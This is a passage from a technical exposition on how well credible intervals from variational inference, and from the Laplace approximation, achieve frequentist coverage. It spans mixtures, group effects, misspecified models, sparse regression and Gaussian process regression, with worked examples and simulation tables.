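The shortfall is zero if the model has no local latent variables or if the family contains the exact distribution of z given x and θ. An ordinary mixture model meets the second condition, because the labels are independent once θ is known and q can give each label any probabilities. In other models the shortfall varies with θ, which can move the peak of M away from the peak of the true likelihood.

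### Wang and Blei's theorem

Suppose the data come from the model with true value θ0. Let θ̂ be the value that maximises M, and let V be the curvature of M at θ0 per observation, meaning minus its matrix of second derivatives divided by n. Wang and Blei's variational Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, as n grows, the fitted q(θ) approaches the member of its family closest to the normal distribution

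N(θ̂, V⁻¹/n)

Here "approaches" means that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, goes to zero.

A full-rank Gaussian family contains this normal distribution, so q converges to it. With a mean-field family, q keeps the centre θ̂ but only the diagonal of the precision matrix nV, so θ_j has variance 1/(nV_jj) under q. This is the formula 1/Λ_jj with Λ = nV.

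The theorem has four main conditions.

- The prior density is continuous and positive near θ0, and its logarithm does not curve too sharply in the tails.
- With enough data, M separates θ0 from any value a fixed distance away.
- At distances of order 1/√n from θ0, M behaves like a quadratic function with curvature nV. Statisticians call this local asymptotic normality.
- The number of global parameters stays fixed, and the optimiser finds the global maximum of the ELBO.

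Wang and Blei note that in practice the algorithms find only local maxima, so the theorem may not cover the resulting fit. The quadratic condition is routine to prove for models without local latent variables, but other models usually need a separate proof. They use earlier results to establish the condition for mixtures of normal distributions, for Poisson regression with group effects, and for the stochastic block model, which sorts the nodes of a network into hidden groups.

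Requiring a fixed number of parameters excludes many models that people fit with VI. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, prove a version of the theorem that allows the number to grow, and apply it to mixtures of multivariate normal distributions. Relaxing this condition does not correct the interval widths, because the mean-field limit can have the wrong width even with two parameters.

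### Models without local latent variables

When the model has no latent variables z, M is the log-likelihood and V is the Fisher information. A full-rank Gaussian fit has the same normal limit as the exact posterior. If the model is correct, the fit's credible intervals reach nominal frequentist coverage for every parameter and every weighted sum of parameters, which is the strongest large-sample guarantee for VI.

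The result extends to families richer than the normal. *Semi-implicit* VI builds q by averaging simple distributions over a flexible mixing distribution, often one that a neural network generates. *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) proves that such a fit inherits the coverage of the exact posterior if the total variation distance between the two goes to zero. This is because when that distance is small, both distributions give nearly the same probability to any interval. A mean-field fit to correlated parameters does not meet this condition. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the distance for θ1 alone is 0.38 at every sample size.

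Mean-field intervals become valid when V is diagonal, meaning the parameters are uncorrelated in the limit. This holds for the mean and variance of a normal distribution, so mean-field intervals for both reach nominal coverage. The interval for a single θ_j becomes valid if the entries of V linking θ_j to the other parameters are zero.

An analyst can sometimes make mean-field intervals valid by removing the posterior correlation between parameters. For example, in a regression of blood pressure on age with known noise variance and flat priors, the posterior correlation between intercept and slope is −0.98 if the ages have mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The correlation is negative because a steeper line through the same data must start lower. Mean-field 95% intervals for the intercept and slope each contain the true value only 30% of the time, however many people are in the study. Subtracting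 50 from every age before fitting removes the correlation, and both intervals then have 95% coverage. The slope means the same thing, and the intercept becomes the expected blood pressure at age 50.

### Why local latent variables make intervals narrower

Local latent variables add a second source of overconfidence. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, studied mean-field fits to models in which each observation has its own latent variable and the observation–latent pairs are independent. They proved that the gap between the centre of q(θ) and the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks faster than the interval's width. The precision of q(θ), however, approaches n times the diagonal of I + I_s, where I is the Fisher information in the observed data and I_s is the extra information that observing the latent variables would add. The interval is therefore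 as narrow as if the latent variables had been observed.

A decomposition of the divergence shows why:

KL(q(θ)q(z), p(θ, z | x)) = KL(q(θ), p(θ | x)) + E_q[KL(q(z), p(z | x, θ))]

The average in the last term is over q(θ). With a single parameter and a fitted variance v, the first term on the right is about ½nIv − ½ log v, up to a constant. The last term arises because the same q(z) is used for every value of θ that q(θ) covers, although the exact label probabilities change with θ. This mismatch grows as q(θ) widens, and the last term is about ½nI_s v. The sum is smallest at v = 1/(n(I + I_s)), whereas the exact posterior variance is 1/(nI).

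An equal mixture of N(θ, 1) and N(−θ, 1) makes the difference easy to compute. If the labels were known, an analyst could flip the sign of every observation from the second cluster and average, and each observation would carry information 1. Hjort and Titterington (2026), in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*, give the information without labels. For an observation x their formula simplifies to

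1 − x² / cosh²(θx)

This averages 0.734 over the data at θ = 1. Under a flat prior, the mean-field update for q(θ) gives a variance of exactly 1/n, whatever the data. The exact posterior variance is about 1.36/n, so the mean-field 95% interval contains the true θ only 91% of the time in the large-n limit. Coverage falls to 75% at θ = 0.5, where the clusters overlap heavily, and is essentially 95% at θ = 2 and above.

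In a paper written in 2010 that appeared online in 2026, Hjort and Titterington prove the same inequality for any mixture of normals whose component means are known multiples of one unknown parameter. The variational precision exceeds the correct one by a term they identify as a variance, so it is never too low.

This contradicts Wang and Blei's formula for the width. In the mixture, M equals the exact log-likelihood, so their theorem would give q(θ) a variance of 1/(0.734n), but direct calculation gives 1/n. Their proof wrongly treats the term ½nI_s v as negligible in large samples. Because v is of order 1/n, the term does not vanish, and at θ = 1 it stays near 0.13. The formula is reliable for models without local latent variables, and for models where the data eventually determine the local variables, so that I_s is zero. The stochastic block model is one of the latter when the network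 has enough links to identify each node's group.

### Wang and Titterington on mixtures

Wang and Titterington (2005), in *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations*, raised this problem fourteen years before Han and Yang. Hjort and Titterington summarise that work and related papers on mixtures. As the sample grows, the variational posterior becomes normal with the correct mean, but its covariance tends to what it would be if the component labels were known. Interval estimates are therefore too narrow at any sample size.

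Hjort and Titterington also analyse mixing weights. If the two cluster distributions are known, only the share β of observations from the first cluster has to be estimated. With observed labels, this is like estimating the bias of a coin, and the variance is β(1 − β)/n. In large samples, the mean-field fit gives this same variance even when the labels are ambiguous. If β is one half and both clusters have standard deviation 1, the limiting coverage of the nominal 95% interval is 62% when the cluster centres are one standard deviation apart, 85% when they are two apart and 94% when they are four apart. If most of the label probabilities in a fitted mixture are close to 0 or 1, little information is missing and this source of overconfidence is small.

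### Group effects and the way a model is written

The loss can be far larger in models with group effects. Suppose observation j in group i is

y_ij = β + u_i + e_ij

where the group effect u_i and the noise e_ij both have variance 1, β has a flat prior, and each of m groups has ten observations. The exact posterior variance of the overall mean β is 1.1/m. A q that treats β as independent of the group effects gives β a variance of 0.1/m, which would be correct if someone had revealed every u_i. The nominal 95% interval covers 45%. Adding groups does not change that figure, and adding observations to each group lowers it, to 15% with a hundred per group.

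An analyst can avoid most of this loss by rewriting the model in terms of the group means a_i = β + u_i. The exact posterior of β is the same, but q now treats β as independent of the a_i. The fitted variance is 1/m, and coverage rises to 94% with ten observations per group. It reaches 95% with a hundred per group, because the data then determine each group mean almost exactly. The original version would do better for VI if each group contained little information.

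Wang and Blei simulated a Poisson regression with group effects, using 50 to 20,000 observations in groups of ten, and fitted it in Stan with both ADVI and MCMC. The variational posteriors for the slopes centred on the true values from about 1,000 observations. The posterior for the intercept did not do so until there were 20,000, because the accuracy of an intercept depends mainly on the number of groups. The variational posteriors were narrower than the MCMC ones. Wang and Blei did not count how often the intervals contained the true values.

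These simulations are also a better guide than the theorems to how much data is enough. Han and Yang's bound on the KL divergence between q(θ) and its normal limit is proportional to (log n)^(d+3)/√n, where d is the number of parameters. With two parameters and a million observations, this expression is about 500, and the bound multiplies it by an unknown constant, so the bound gives no assurance at any realistic sample size.

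### When the centre is wrong: a mixture with hard labels

In the mixtures so far, q could give each label any probabilities. Some algorithms, such as k-means clustering, instead assign each observation wholly to one cluster, which means q(z) must put all its probability on a single set of labels. The variational family then no longer contains the exact distribution of the labels, so M differs from the log-likelihood.

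Take the equal mixture of N(θ, 1) and N(−θ, 1) again, with θ positive. The best hard label for an observation is its sign, so

M(θ) = −½ Σ (|x_i| − θ)² + constant

This is largest when θ is the mean of the |x_i|, and its curvature is n. With a flat prior, the nominal 95% interval is the mean of the |x_i| plus or minus 1.96/√n.

The estimate is biased because some observations from the positive cluster fall below zero. They receive the wrong label and count as positive values, which raises the average. The mean of |X| is

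θ(1 − 2Φ(−θ)) + √(2/π) e^(−θ²/2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At θ = 1 this is 0.683 + 0.484 = 1.167, so the estimate converges to 1.167 instead of 1.

With 100 observations, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.080 and the interval extends 0.196 on each side. The interval contains the true value whenever the estimate is below 1.196, which happens 64% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the interval extends 0.062 on each side and contains the true value only if the estimate is below 1.062. That is more than four standard deviations below the estimate's average, and it happens in about two of every 100,000 data sets.

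| True θ | Limit of the estimate | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.167 | 64% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.017 | 95% | 92% | 61% |
| 3 | 3.0008 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

More data make these intervals worse, because the width shrinks and the bias does not. Even at θ = 3, where the bias is only 0.0008, coverage would fall to 83% with about 1.7 million observations. A simulation on small data sets would not reveal the problem, because coverage is 92% at θ = 1 and n = 25.

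The centre of the interval can also be wrong under ordinary mean-field VI. State space models describe noisy observations of a hidden quantity that changes over time, with each latent variable depending on the one before. Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations*, proved that in linear models of this type the mean-field estimator converges to the true value if the noise variances are small enough, but that neither it nor the variational Bayes estimator always does. Han and Yang cite that negative result as their reason for assuming that the pairs of observation and latent variable are independent of one another.

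### When the model is wrong

All the guarantees so far assume that the model is correct. If the model is misspecified, the estimate converges to θ*, the parameter value whose distribution is closest in KL divergence to the one that produced the data. An interval can then at best cover θ*, and whether θ* is of interest depends on the problem.

The width is also in doubt. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, set out the standard theory using two matrices, both evaluated at θ*:

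- V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation, with the sign reversed.
- D is the average of the score times its own transpose, where the score is the slope of that log-likelihood.

The maximum likelihood estimate varies around θ* with the sandwich covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. The exact posterior has covariance V⁻¹/n, by a 2012 theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart. These covariances are equal when the model is correct, because then D = V. When the model is wrong they generally differ, and exact credible intervals need not have nominal coverage even with unlimited data.

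Wang and Blei proved the matching result for VI in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019). The mean-field posterior centres on θ*, and its precision matrix is the diagonal of nV. Across repeated samples, the variational mean has the sandwich covariance. They point out that intervals from a variational posterior narrower than the exact one do not necessarily undercover, because the exact intervals may be too wide.

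Both effects appear in a regression with flat priors where the model fixes the noise variance at the wrong value. The sandwich covariance is then V⁻¹/n times the ratio of actual to assumed noise variance. The table shows the frequentist coverage of nominal 95% intervals for one coefficient, using the running example's correlation of ρ = 0.9.

| Actual noise variance ÷ assumed | Exact posterior | Mean-field fit |
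|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 77% |
| 1 | 95% | 61% |
| 3 | 74% | 38% |

If the actual noise variance were 0.19 times the assumed one, the two errors would cancel and the mean-field interval for each coefficient would cover exactly 95%. The interval for the sum of the coefficients would still be too narrow, so correct coverage for one parameter is weak evidence of correct coverage for others.

Wang and Blei proved that, even when the model is misspecified, the variational and exact posteriors predict new observations almost identically as data accumulate, because both concentrate at θ*. Since the model is wrong, both sets of predictions still differ from the true distribution. They conclude that someone who wants predictions should improve the model before the approximation. In their simulations, they fitted a Poisson regression to counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows, and a topic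 model with ten topics to documents generated from fifteen. In both, VI and MCMC predicted about equally well once the data sets were large. The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters. It covers only predictions of new observations, so it gives no reason to trust a variational interval for a coefficient.

Wang and Blei extend their theory to models with local latent variables by treating M as the log-likelihood of a substitute model. For the hard-label mixture at θ = 1, the substitute model has V = 1 and D = 0.64, so the sandwich variance is 0.64/n around the limit 1.167. Repairing the interval with this variance makes it correctly reflect how much the estimate varies, but also makes it narrower and leaves it with the same wrong centre. At n = 100, its coverage of the true value falls from 64% to 45%.

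Several methods aim to recover the sandwich covariance or nominal coverage from variational fits. Han and Yang refit with randomly weighted data, Fan and colleagues average fits to resampled data sets, and Liu and Li raise the likelihood to a power chosen to give intervals their nominal coverage. None of these methods changes the value the estimate converges to, so an analyst needs separate reasons to believe that value is correct.

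## Sparse regression and Gaussian process models

The variational Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a fixed number of global parameters. That assumption fails for sparse regression, which may have more coefficients than observations, and for Gaussian process models, which estimate a whole function rather than a fixed set of parameters. Standard variational approximations usually give intervals that are too narrow in sparse regression and too wide in Gaussian process regression.

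### Why mean-field intervals fail in sparse regression

A study might measure 1,000 genes in 100 patients to estimate how strongly one gene affects a blood marker. The usual model is Y = Xβ + noise, with one coefficient per gene. Because there are more coefficients than patients, infinitely many values of β fit the data perfectly. Sparse regression addresses this by assuming that most coefficients are zero.

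The spike-and-slab prior expresses that assumption. Each coefficient is exactly zero with some large probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide distribution (the slab). The slab is often a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal. The exact posterior is an average over every possible set of nonzero coefficients, and with 1,000 genes there are about 10^301 such sets. MCMC samplers often move between the sets too slowly to be useful.

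The mean-field approximation treats the coefficients as independent and gives each one its own spike and normal slab. Suppose that every column of X has sum of squares n, the noise variance is 1, and the data make clear which coefficients are nonzero. The posterior for those coefficients is then roughly normal, and every diagonal entry of its precision matrix is n. The mean-field fit therefore gives each one a variance of 1/n, however correlated the covariates are.

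If two covariates with correlation c both affect the response, the exact posterior variance of each coefficient is 1/(n(1 − c²)). This is the running example with ρ = −c, so at c = 0.9 the nominal 95% interval has 61% coverage.

Strong correlation between covariates can also shift the centre of a credible interval. When two covariates are nearly the same, a mean-field fit can drop one and attribute its effect to the other. The interval for the dropped coefficient then sits at zero, and widening it by a modest factor would not correct the error.

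### Treating one coefficient separately

*A variational Bayes approach to debiased inference for low-dimensional parameters* (Castillo, L'Huillier and colleagues, 2024) keeps the mean-field approximation for the nuisance coefficients, which are of no direct interest, but treats the target coefficient β1 more carefully. It rewrites the model so that the target has no posterior correlation with the rest, an idea similar to subtracting the mean age in the blood pressure regression.

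Let X1 be the target's column, and let γ_i = X1ᵀX_i / ‖X1‖² be the slope from regressing column i on X1. Define

β1* = β1 + γ_2 β_2 + … + γ_p β_p

β1* is the slope that a regression of Y on X1 alone would estimate. It equals the effect of X1 plus the effects of the other covariates, each weighted by how closely that covariate follows X1. The likelihood splits into one factor that involves only β1* and another that involves only the nuisance coefficients. If β1* and the nuisance coefficients are independent in the prior, they are also independent in the exact posterior, so an approximation adds no error by treating them as independent.

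The method has four steps.

1. Remove from Y, and from every other column, the part that lies along X1. This leaves a regression for the nuisance coefficients alone, with n − 1 observations.
2. Fit the usual mean-field spike-and-slab approximation to that regression. Existing software can do this without changes.
3. Draw the nuisance coefficients from the fit and, independently, draw β1* from its exact posterior. Under a flat prior and noise variance 1, that posterior is N(X1ᵀY/‖X1‖², 1/‖X1‖²).
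4. Compute β1 = β1* − Σ γ_i β_i for each pair of draws, and read the interval off the 2.5% and 97.5% points.

In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the exact variance of β1 is 1. The variance of β1* is 0.19, the same as in the ordinary mean-field fit, and subtracting γ_2 β_2 adds 0.81, which brings the total to 1. The method is therefore exact with a single nuisance coefficient but approximate with more, because step 2 still ignores the correlations among the nuisance coefficients.

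The random draws in step 3 matter even when the covariates are uncorrelated. In a simulation with 100 observations and 200 covariates, fixing the nuisance coefficients at their fitted means lowered coverage from 95% to 90%.

### What the theorem covers

Castillo and colleagues proved a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for this method. As n and p grow, the variational posterior for β1 approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimator, with variance 1/‖X1‖², so the frequentist coverage of its credible intervals approaches the nominal level.

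The main condition is that the target's covariate is only weakly correlated with every other covariate. Roughly, the largest correlation times k√(log p) must go to zero, where k is the number of nonzero coefficients. If the entries of X are independent standard normal draws, it is enough for k to be small compared with √n / log p and for log p to be small compared with n^(1/3). With 10,000 observations and 10,000 covariates, √n / log p is about 11, so the theorem covers only problems with a few nonzero coefficients. The noise variance must also be known.

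The prior on β1* must have heavy enough tails. A flat or Laplace prior works, but a normal prior has to be wide relative to the unknown coefficients. In one simulation with large coefficients, a normal prior with standard deviation 1 gave 23% coverage, while the flat and Laplace priors gave 97%.

The theorem's limiting variance, 1/‖X1‖², is the same as the one mean-field VI already gives when the covariates are nearly uncorrelated, so the theorem does not explain why the method beats ordinary mean-field VI. The support for the method under strong correlation comes from simulations and an informal variance calculation.

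### Simulated coverage against the alternatives

Castillo and colleagues compared four kinds of nominal 95% interval for one coefficient, using 500 simulated data sets per setting. One came from their method and one from ordinary mean-field VI. The other two were frequentist intervals based on the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets many to zero. These two, from Zhang and Zhang and from Javanmard and Montanari, correct for the bias that shrinkage causes.

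The table shows coverage, with average interval length in brackets. The last two rows combine real gene measurements from a study of riboflavin production with simulated responses, and show averages over 100 randomly chosen target genes.

| Correlation between covariates | n, p, nonzero coefficients | New method | Mean-field | Zhang–Zhang | Javanmard–Montanari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 1,000, 3 | 95% (0.40) | 95% (0.40) | 89% (0.47) | 98% (0.85) |
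| 0.25 | 400, 1,500, 32 | 99% (0.33) | 75% (0.20) | 85% (0.25) | 64% (0.66) |
| 0.5 | 500, 1,000, 10 | 99% (0.36) | 83% (0.18) | 96% (0.27) | 21% (0.58) |
| 0.9 | 200, 800, 10 | 100% (1.87) | 1% (0.28) | 94% (1.06) | 26% (1.44) |
| Real genes, target not zero | 71, 4,088, 5 | 90.5% (0.61) | 26% (0.46) | 97% (4.69) | 30% (1.91) |
| Real genes, target zero | 71, 4,088, 5 | 86% (0.65) | 98% (0.45) | 100% (4.66) | 99% (1.41) |

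Mean-field VI did best when the true coefficient was zero, because the spike let it find the exact answer. Testing it mostly on null effects would therefore give a favourable impression. At correlation 0.9 its coverage was 1%, far lower than narrow intervals alone would explain. The centres of its intervals missed the true value of 5.3 by 3.6 on average, as we would expect if the fit often dropped the target covariate.

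The new method tends to overcover when the correlations are strong, and the informal calculation predicts by how much. Suppose k covariates matter and each pair has correlation c. In units of 1/n, the three variances of the target coefficient are:

- if we knew which coefficients were nonzero: (1 + (k − 2)c) / ((1 − c)(1 + (k − 1)c))
- ordinary mean-field: 1
- new method: 1 + (k − 1)c² / (1 − c²)

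For k = 10 and c = 0.5 these variances are 1.82, 1 and 4. If the intervals are centred correctly, the mean-field interval should cover 85% and the new one 99.6%. The simulation in the third row gave 83% and 99.4%. At c = 0.9 the variances are 9, 1 and 39, so the new interval is about twice as wide as it needs to be. Zhang and Zhang's interval was much shorter in that setting and still covered 94%.

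The method also reproduces much of the correlation between coefficients. Castillo and colleagues built joint 95% regions for six coefficients, with 400 observations, 1,000 covariates and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring covariates. Their regions had 97% coverage, against 62% for mean-field VI and 14% for Javanmard and Montanari's method. They were about a third larger in volume than regions built knowing which coefficients were nonzero.

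The weakest results came from noisy or very small data sets. With 100 observations, uncorrelated covariates and a noise standard deviation of 4, coverage was 83% for the new method and 80% for mean-field VI. The average interval length was 1.35, but would have been about 1.57 with the correct noise variance, so underestimating the noise caused part of the shortfall. There was also some undercoverage on the riboflavin data, which had 71 observations.

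One fit took about 0.3 seconds in the smallest setting, compared with 0.16 seconds for mean-field VI. However, the first step depends on the target, so computing separate intervals for all 1,000 coefficients requires 1,000 fits.

*Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) starts from a similar mean-field fit but then corrects the posterior. It also finds that credible intervals from the uncorrected fit generally miss the nominal coverage.

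### Regression with weak signals

Sparse methods rely on a few effects that stand out. For weak signals, *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) finds that exact credible intervals have 95% coverage if the prior is correct, while mean-field intervals can cover more or less than that, depending on the problem. The mean-field variance does not converge to the exact variance.

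Estimating the prior from the same data adds another error. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) studies credible intervals that treat the estimated prior as the true one. These intervals have the right probability under the posterior with the estimated prior, but generally too little under the posterior with the true prior. When the signal is strong, the two posteriors merge and this shortfall disappears.

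### Gaussian processes and inducing variables

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function f from observations y_i = f(x_i) + noise. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values of f at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The analyst specifies this prior with a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values of f at any two points and determines how smooth functions drawn from the prior are.

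The exact posterior is another Gaussian process with an explicit formula, but computing it takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². The usual shortcut, which Titsias introduced in 2009, summarises f with m inducing variables, where m is much smaller than n. These may be the values of f at m chosen points or its weights on m basis functions. VI fits a normal distribution to the inducing variables and, given those variables, keeps the prior's conditional distribution for the rest of f. This reduces the time to order nm².

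The effect on intervals is easiest to see with basis functions. Write f as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, where the prior gives the weight on wave j a variance of λ_j. If the inputs are spread evenly and the noise variance is σ², the exact posterior variance of that weight is about

λ_j σ² / (σ² + nλ_j)

The approximation gives the first m weights almost the same variance as the exact posterior does. Every later weight keeps its prior mean of 0 and its prior variance λ_j, as if there were no data about it. The variances of these later weights are therefore too large, unlike those from a mean-field fit, which are too small for each parameter.

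### How many inducing variables?

Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022) analysed this wave-by-wave version in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*. Let s be the smoothness of the true function, r the smoothness of the prior, and d the number of input dimensions, where larger values of s and r mean smoother functions. They first asked how fast the posterior contracts, meaning how fast its probability concentrates around the true function as the number of observations n grows. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−s/(d+2s)) for all functions of smoothness s.

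The variational posterior reaches this rate if r = s and m is at least of order

n^(d/(d+2s))

With fewer inducing variables, no prior achieves the best rate for every function of that smoothness. Using more does not improve the rate, because the data contain little information about the remaining weights. The proof of the upper bound works only if m grows more slowly than √n. This restriction is technical, and an earlier contraction result by the same group avoids it.

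With one input and 10,000 observations, a function with s = 2 requires about 6 inducing variables, and a rougher function with s = 0.5 requires about 100. With ten inputs, 1,000 observations and s = 0.5, the number rises to 534, so using inducing variables saves little computation. These figures omit a constant that depends on the noise and the kernel.

### Failures of the prior and failures of the approximation

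Nieman and colleagues then asked how often a credible set contains the true function. Their set is a ball of functions around the posterior mean, large enough to hold 95% of the variational probability. Distance is the root-mean-square difference between two functions, averaged over the inputs. Coverage depends on a ratio:

(squared bias of the posterior mean + its variance over repeated data sets) / spread of the variational posterior

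If the ratio goes to zero, coverage goes to 100%. If it stays bounded, the ball covers the truth once we enlarge it by a factor that grows slowly with n. If it goes to infinity, coverage goes to zero, and no fixed enlargement helps.

For kernels whose λ_j fall as a power of j, such as the widely used Matérn family, this gives three cases.

- **The prior is rougher than the truth (r < s).** The enlarged ball covers the truth for any number of inducing variables. With too few of them, coverage tends to 100% even without enlargement, because the unlearned weights make the ball very large.
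- **The prior matches the truth (r = s).** The enlarged ball covers the truth.
- **The prior is smoother than the truth (r > s).** For some functions coverage falls to zero, whatever the number of inducing variables.

The last failure comes from the prior, so the exact posterior has it too. A very smooth prior concentrates the high-frequency weights near zero. If the true weights are larger, the posterior mean shrinks them too much and the credible intervals are too narrow. The same thing happened in the one-observation example when the truth lay far from the prior mean.

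Too few inducing variables usually cause the opposite problem, an interval that covers the truth but is too wide to be useful. The extra width can even hide a bad prior. Nieman and colleagues proved that, for a kernel whose λ_j fall exponentially, coverage tends to 100% for every bounded function when m is too small.

Their numerical study used 2,500 observations of a rough function with s = 0.5, for which the threshold is 50 inducing variables. They tried 30 and 60, chosen in four ways. Two used basis functions, and the other two used points that were either equally spaced or drawn at random by a scheme that spreads them out. With 30 inducing variables, all the 95% bands were too wide. With 60, they looked close to the exact ones, except perhaps for the randomly drawn points. The bands contained the true function with both 30 and 60. When points were used, the bands were narrow near them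 and wider in between.

The study plots individual fits, so it does not measure how often the bands cover the truth. Its stated settings also suggest a less favourable result. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and λ_j = 1/j², the data inform roughly 500 weights. Under the variance formula, the band with 60 inducing variables is then about 2.3 times as wide as the exact one on average. The threshold shows how m should grow with n, but not which m to use for a given data set.

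Nieman and colleagues also used 100 inducing variables to fit 9,240 hourly readings from a tin oxide gas sensor. The example shows that the method is practical, but it can't be used to check coverage because the true function is unknown.

### Intervals at a single point

Most users want an interval for f at one input, which a guarantee for a ball of functions does not provide. *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression with a Brownian motion prior* (Travis and Ray, 2023) studies this case for one-dimensional inputs, using a rescaled Brownian motion prior and inducing variables taken from the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix.

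They proved that this approximation never makes the interval narrower than the exact one. It also never increases the variance of the posterior mean over repeated data sets. Only a larger bias can therefore reduce coverage below that of the exact posterior.

With enough inducing variables, the limiting coverage of a 95% interval depends on how smooth the prior is compared with the true function. If the prior is rougher, coverage tends to 99.4%, because the posterior variance is twice the variance of the posterior mean and the bias is negligible, as at θ = 0 in the one-observation example. In that case a nominal 83% interval would have 95% coverage. If the prior and the true function are equally smooth, the limit can be anywhere from near zero to 99.4%, depending on the function. If the prior is smoother, coverage tends to zero for some functions.

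To check this, Travis and Ray simulated 500 data sets per setting and computed nominal 90% intervals at x = 0.5, the sharpest point of the function |x − 0.5|^s. They set up all the priors for functions of smoothness 0.5.

| Smoothness of the true function | n | Brownian motion prior | Matérn prior | Squared exponential prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 74% | 84% | 88% |
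| 0.3 | 500 | 25% | 47% | 71% |

The variational posterior, with between 106 and 316 inducing variables, gave the same coverage as the exact posterior in every cell, to the nearest percentage point, so all of the undercoverage came from the prior. The squared exponential prior, whose functions are extremely smooth, does not follow the theory for Brownian motion, and Travis and Ray warn against applying their results to this prior.

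With 1,000 observations and s = 1, cutting the number of inducing variables to about 5 raised coverage to 100% for all three priors. The intervals became 24% longer under the Brownian motion prior and about four times as long under the squared exponential prior. In ten dimensions with 500 observations, however, using far too few inducing variables lowered coverage from 100% to 93% because the estimate was worse, even though the intervals were longer.

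The divergence is again a poor guide to the intervals, this time in the other direction. Travis and Ray proved that the KL divergence from the exact posterior can grow without bound while the pointwise intervals keep the same limiting coverage. Adding inducing variables until the intervals stop changing deals with the approximation, even if the divergence is still large, but it doesn't remove the risk from a prior that is too smooth.

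### Choosing the smoothness from the data

These coverage results assume that the analyst fixes the smoothness of the prior in advance. In practice, software usually chooses the kernel's settings by maximising the ELBO on the same data. Nieman and Szabó (2025) proved in *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression* that a version of this works for estimation. They put a prior on a grid of kernel settings, fit an approximation for each one, and keep the fit with the highest ELBO. The resulting posterior contracts at the best possible rate over a range of smoothness levels, even though the analyst doesn't know the true smoothness.

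Their theorems concern contraction and do not guarantee coverage. Travis and Ray note that intervals that adapt to an unknown smoothness usually need further assumptions about the true function, such as self-similarity, meaning it looks about equally rough at every scale. Without such an assumption, a function can look smooth at the scales the data resolve but be rough at finer ones, so one cannot tell from the data that the chosen prior is too smooth.

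## Laplace, expectation propagation and neural posterior estimators

Other approximate methods err differently from variational inference. The Laplace approximation often puts the interval in the wrong place when the posterior is skewed. Expectation propagation tends to give wider intervals than mean-field variational inference. Approximate Bayesian computation gives intervals that are too wide and can also be off-centre. Neural posterior estimators are often overconfident when trained on too few simulations.

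### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the posterior mode. Its precision matrix is minus the matrix of second derivatives of log p(θ | y) at the mode. Because the approximation uses the whole matrix, it keeps the correlations between parameters. In the running example it gives θ1 the exact interval, ±1.96, for every ρ.

The Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the posterior is not normal. Suppose an analyst observes three events in one year, models the count as Poisson with rate λ per year, and uses a flat prior. The log posterior is 3 log λ − λ plus a constant. It peaks at λ = 3, where its second derivative is −3/λ² = −1/3, so the approximation is N(3, 3) and the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 6.39. The exact posterior is a gamma distribution with a long right tail. The Laplace interval includes impossible negative rates and leaves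 out 12% of the posterior probability, all of it above the upper end.

Working with log λ helps. The change of variable makes the log posterior 4 log λ − λ, and the Laplace approximation is then a normal distribution for log λ with mean log 4 = 1.386 and variance 1/4.

| Method | 95% interval for the rate | Posterior probability below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.09 to 8.77 | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
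| Laplace for λ | −0.39 to 6.39 | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Laplace for log λ | 1.50 to 10.66 | 6.6% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Laplace for log λ, mean corrected | 1.32 to 9.41 | 4.6% | 94% | 1.6% |

The Laplace interval for λ also has poor frequentist coverage. If the true rate is 3, the interval contains it in 80% of repeated years, compared with 97% for the exact interval. A year with no events counts as a miss, because the log posterior then has no curvature and the method gives no interval.

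Laplace intervals can be too narrow or too wide, because they are based on the curvature at the posterior's peak, which is a poor guide to the tails. For a posterior shaped like Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the nominal 95% interval contains 87% of the probability. For a flat-topped posterior proportional to exp(−θ⁴), the curvature at the peak is zero, so the interval is infinitely wide.

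*How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) derives error bounds that an analyst can compute for a finite data set. In its one-parameter argument, the error terms shrink like 1/√n and grow with the slope of the log prior and the third derivative of the log-likelihood, which measures how lopsided the peak is. In the Poisson example, this derivative, measured in posterior standard deviations, is 1.15 for λ and 0.5 for log λ. With 100 events these fall to 0.2 and 0.1, and even the interval for λ contains 94.8% of the posterior. A bound on the total variation distance is especially useful because, if that distance is at most 0.02, a 95% Laplace interval must contain between 93% and 97% of the exact posterior.

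### Moving the centre of a Laplace interval

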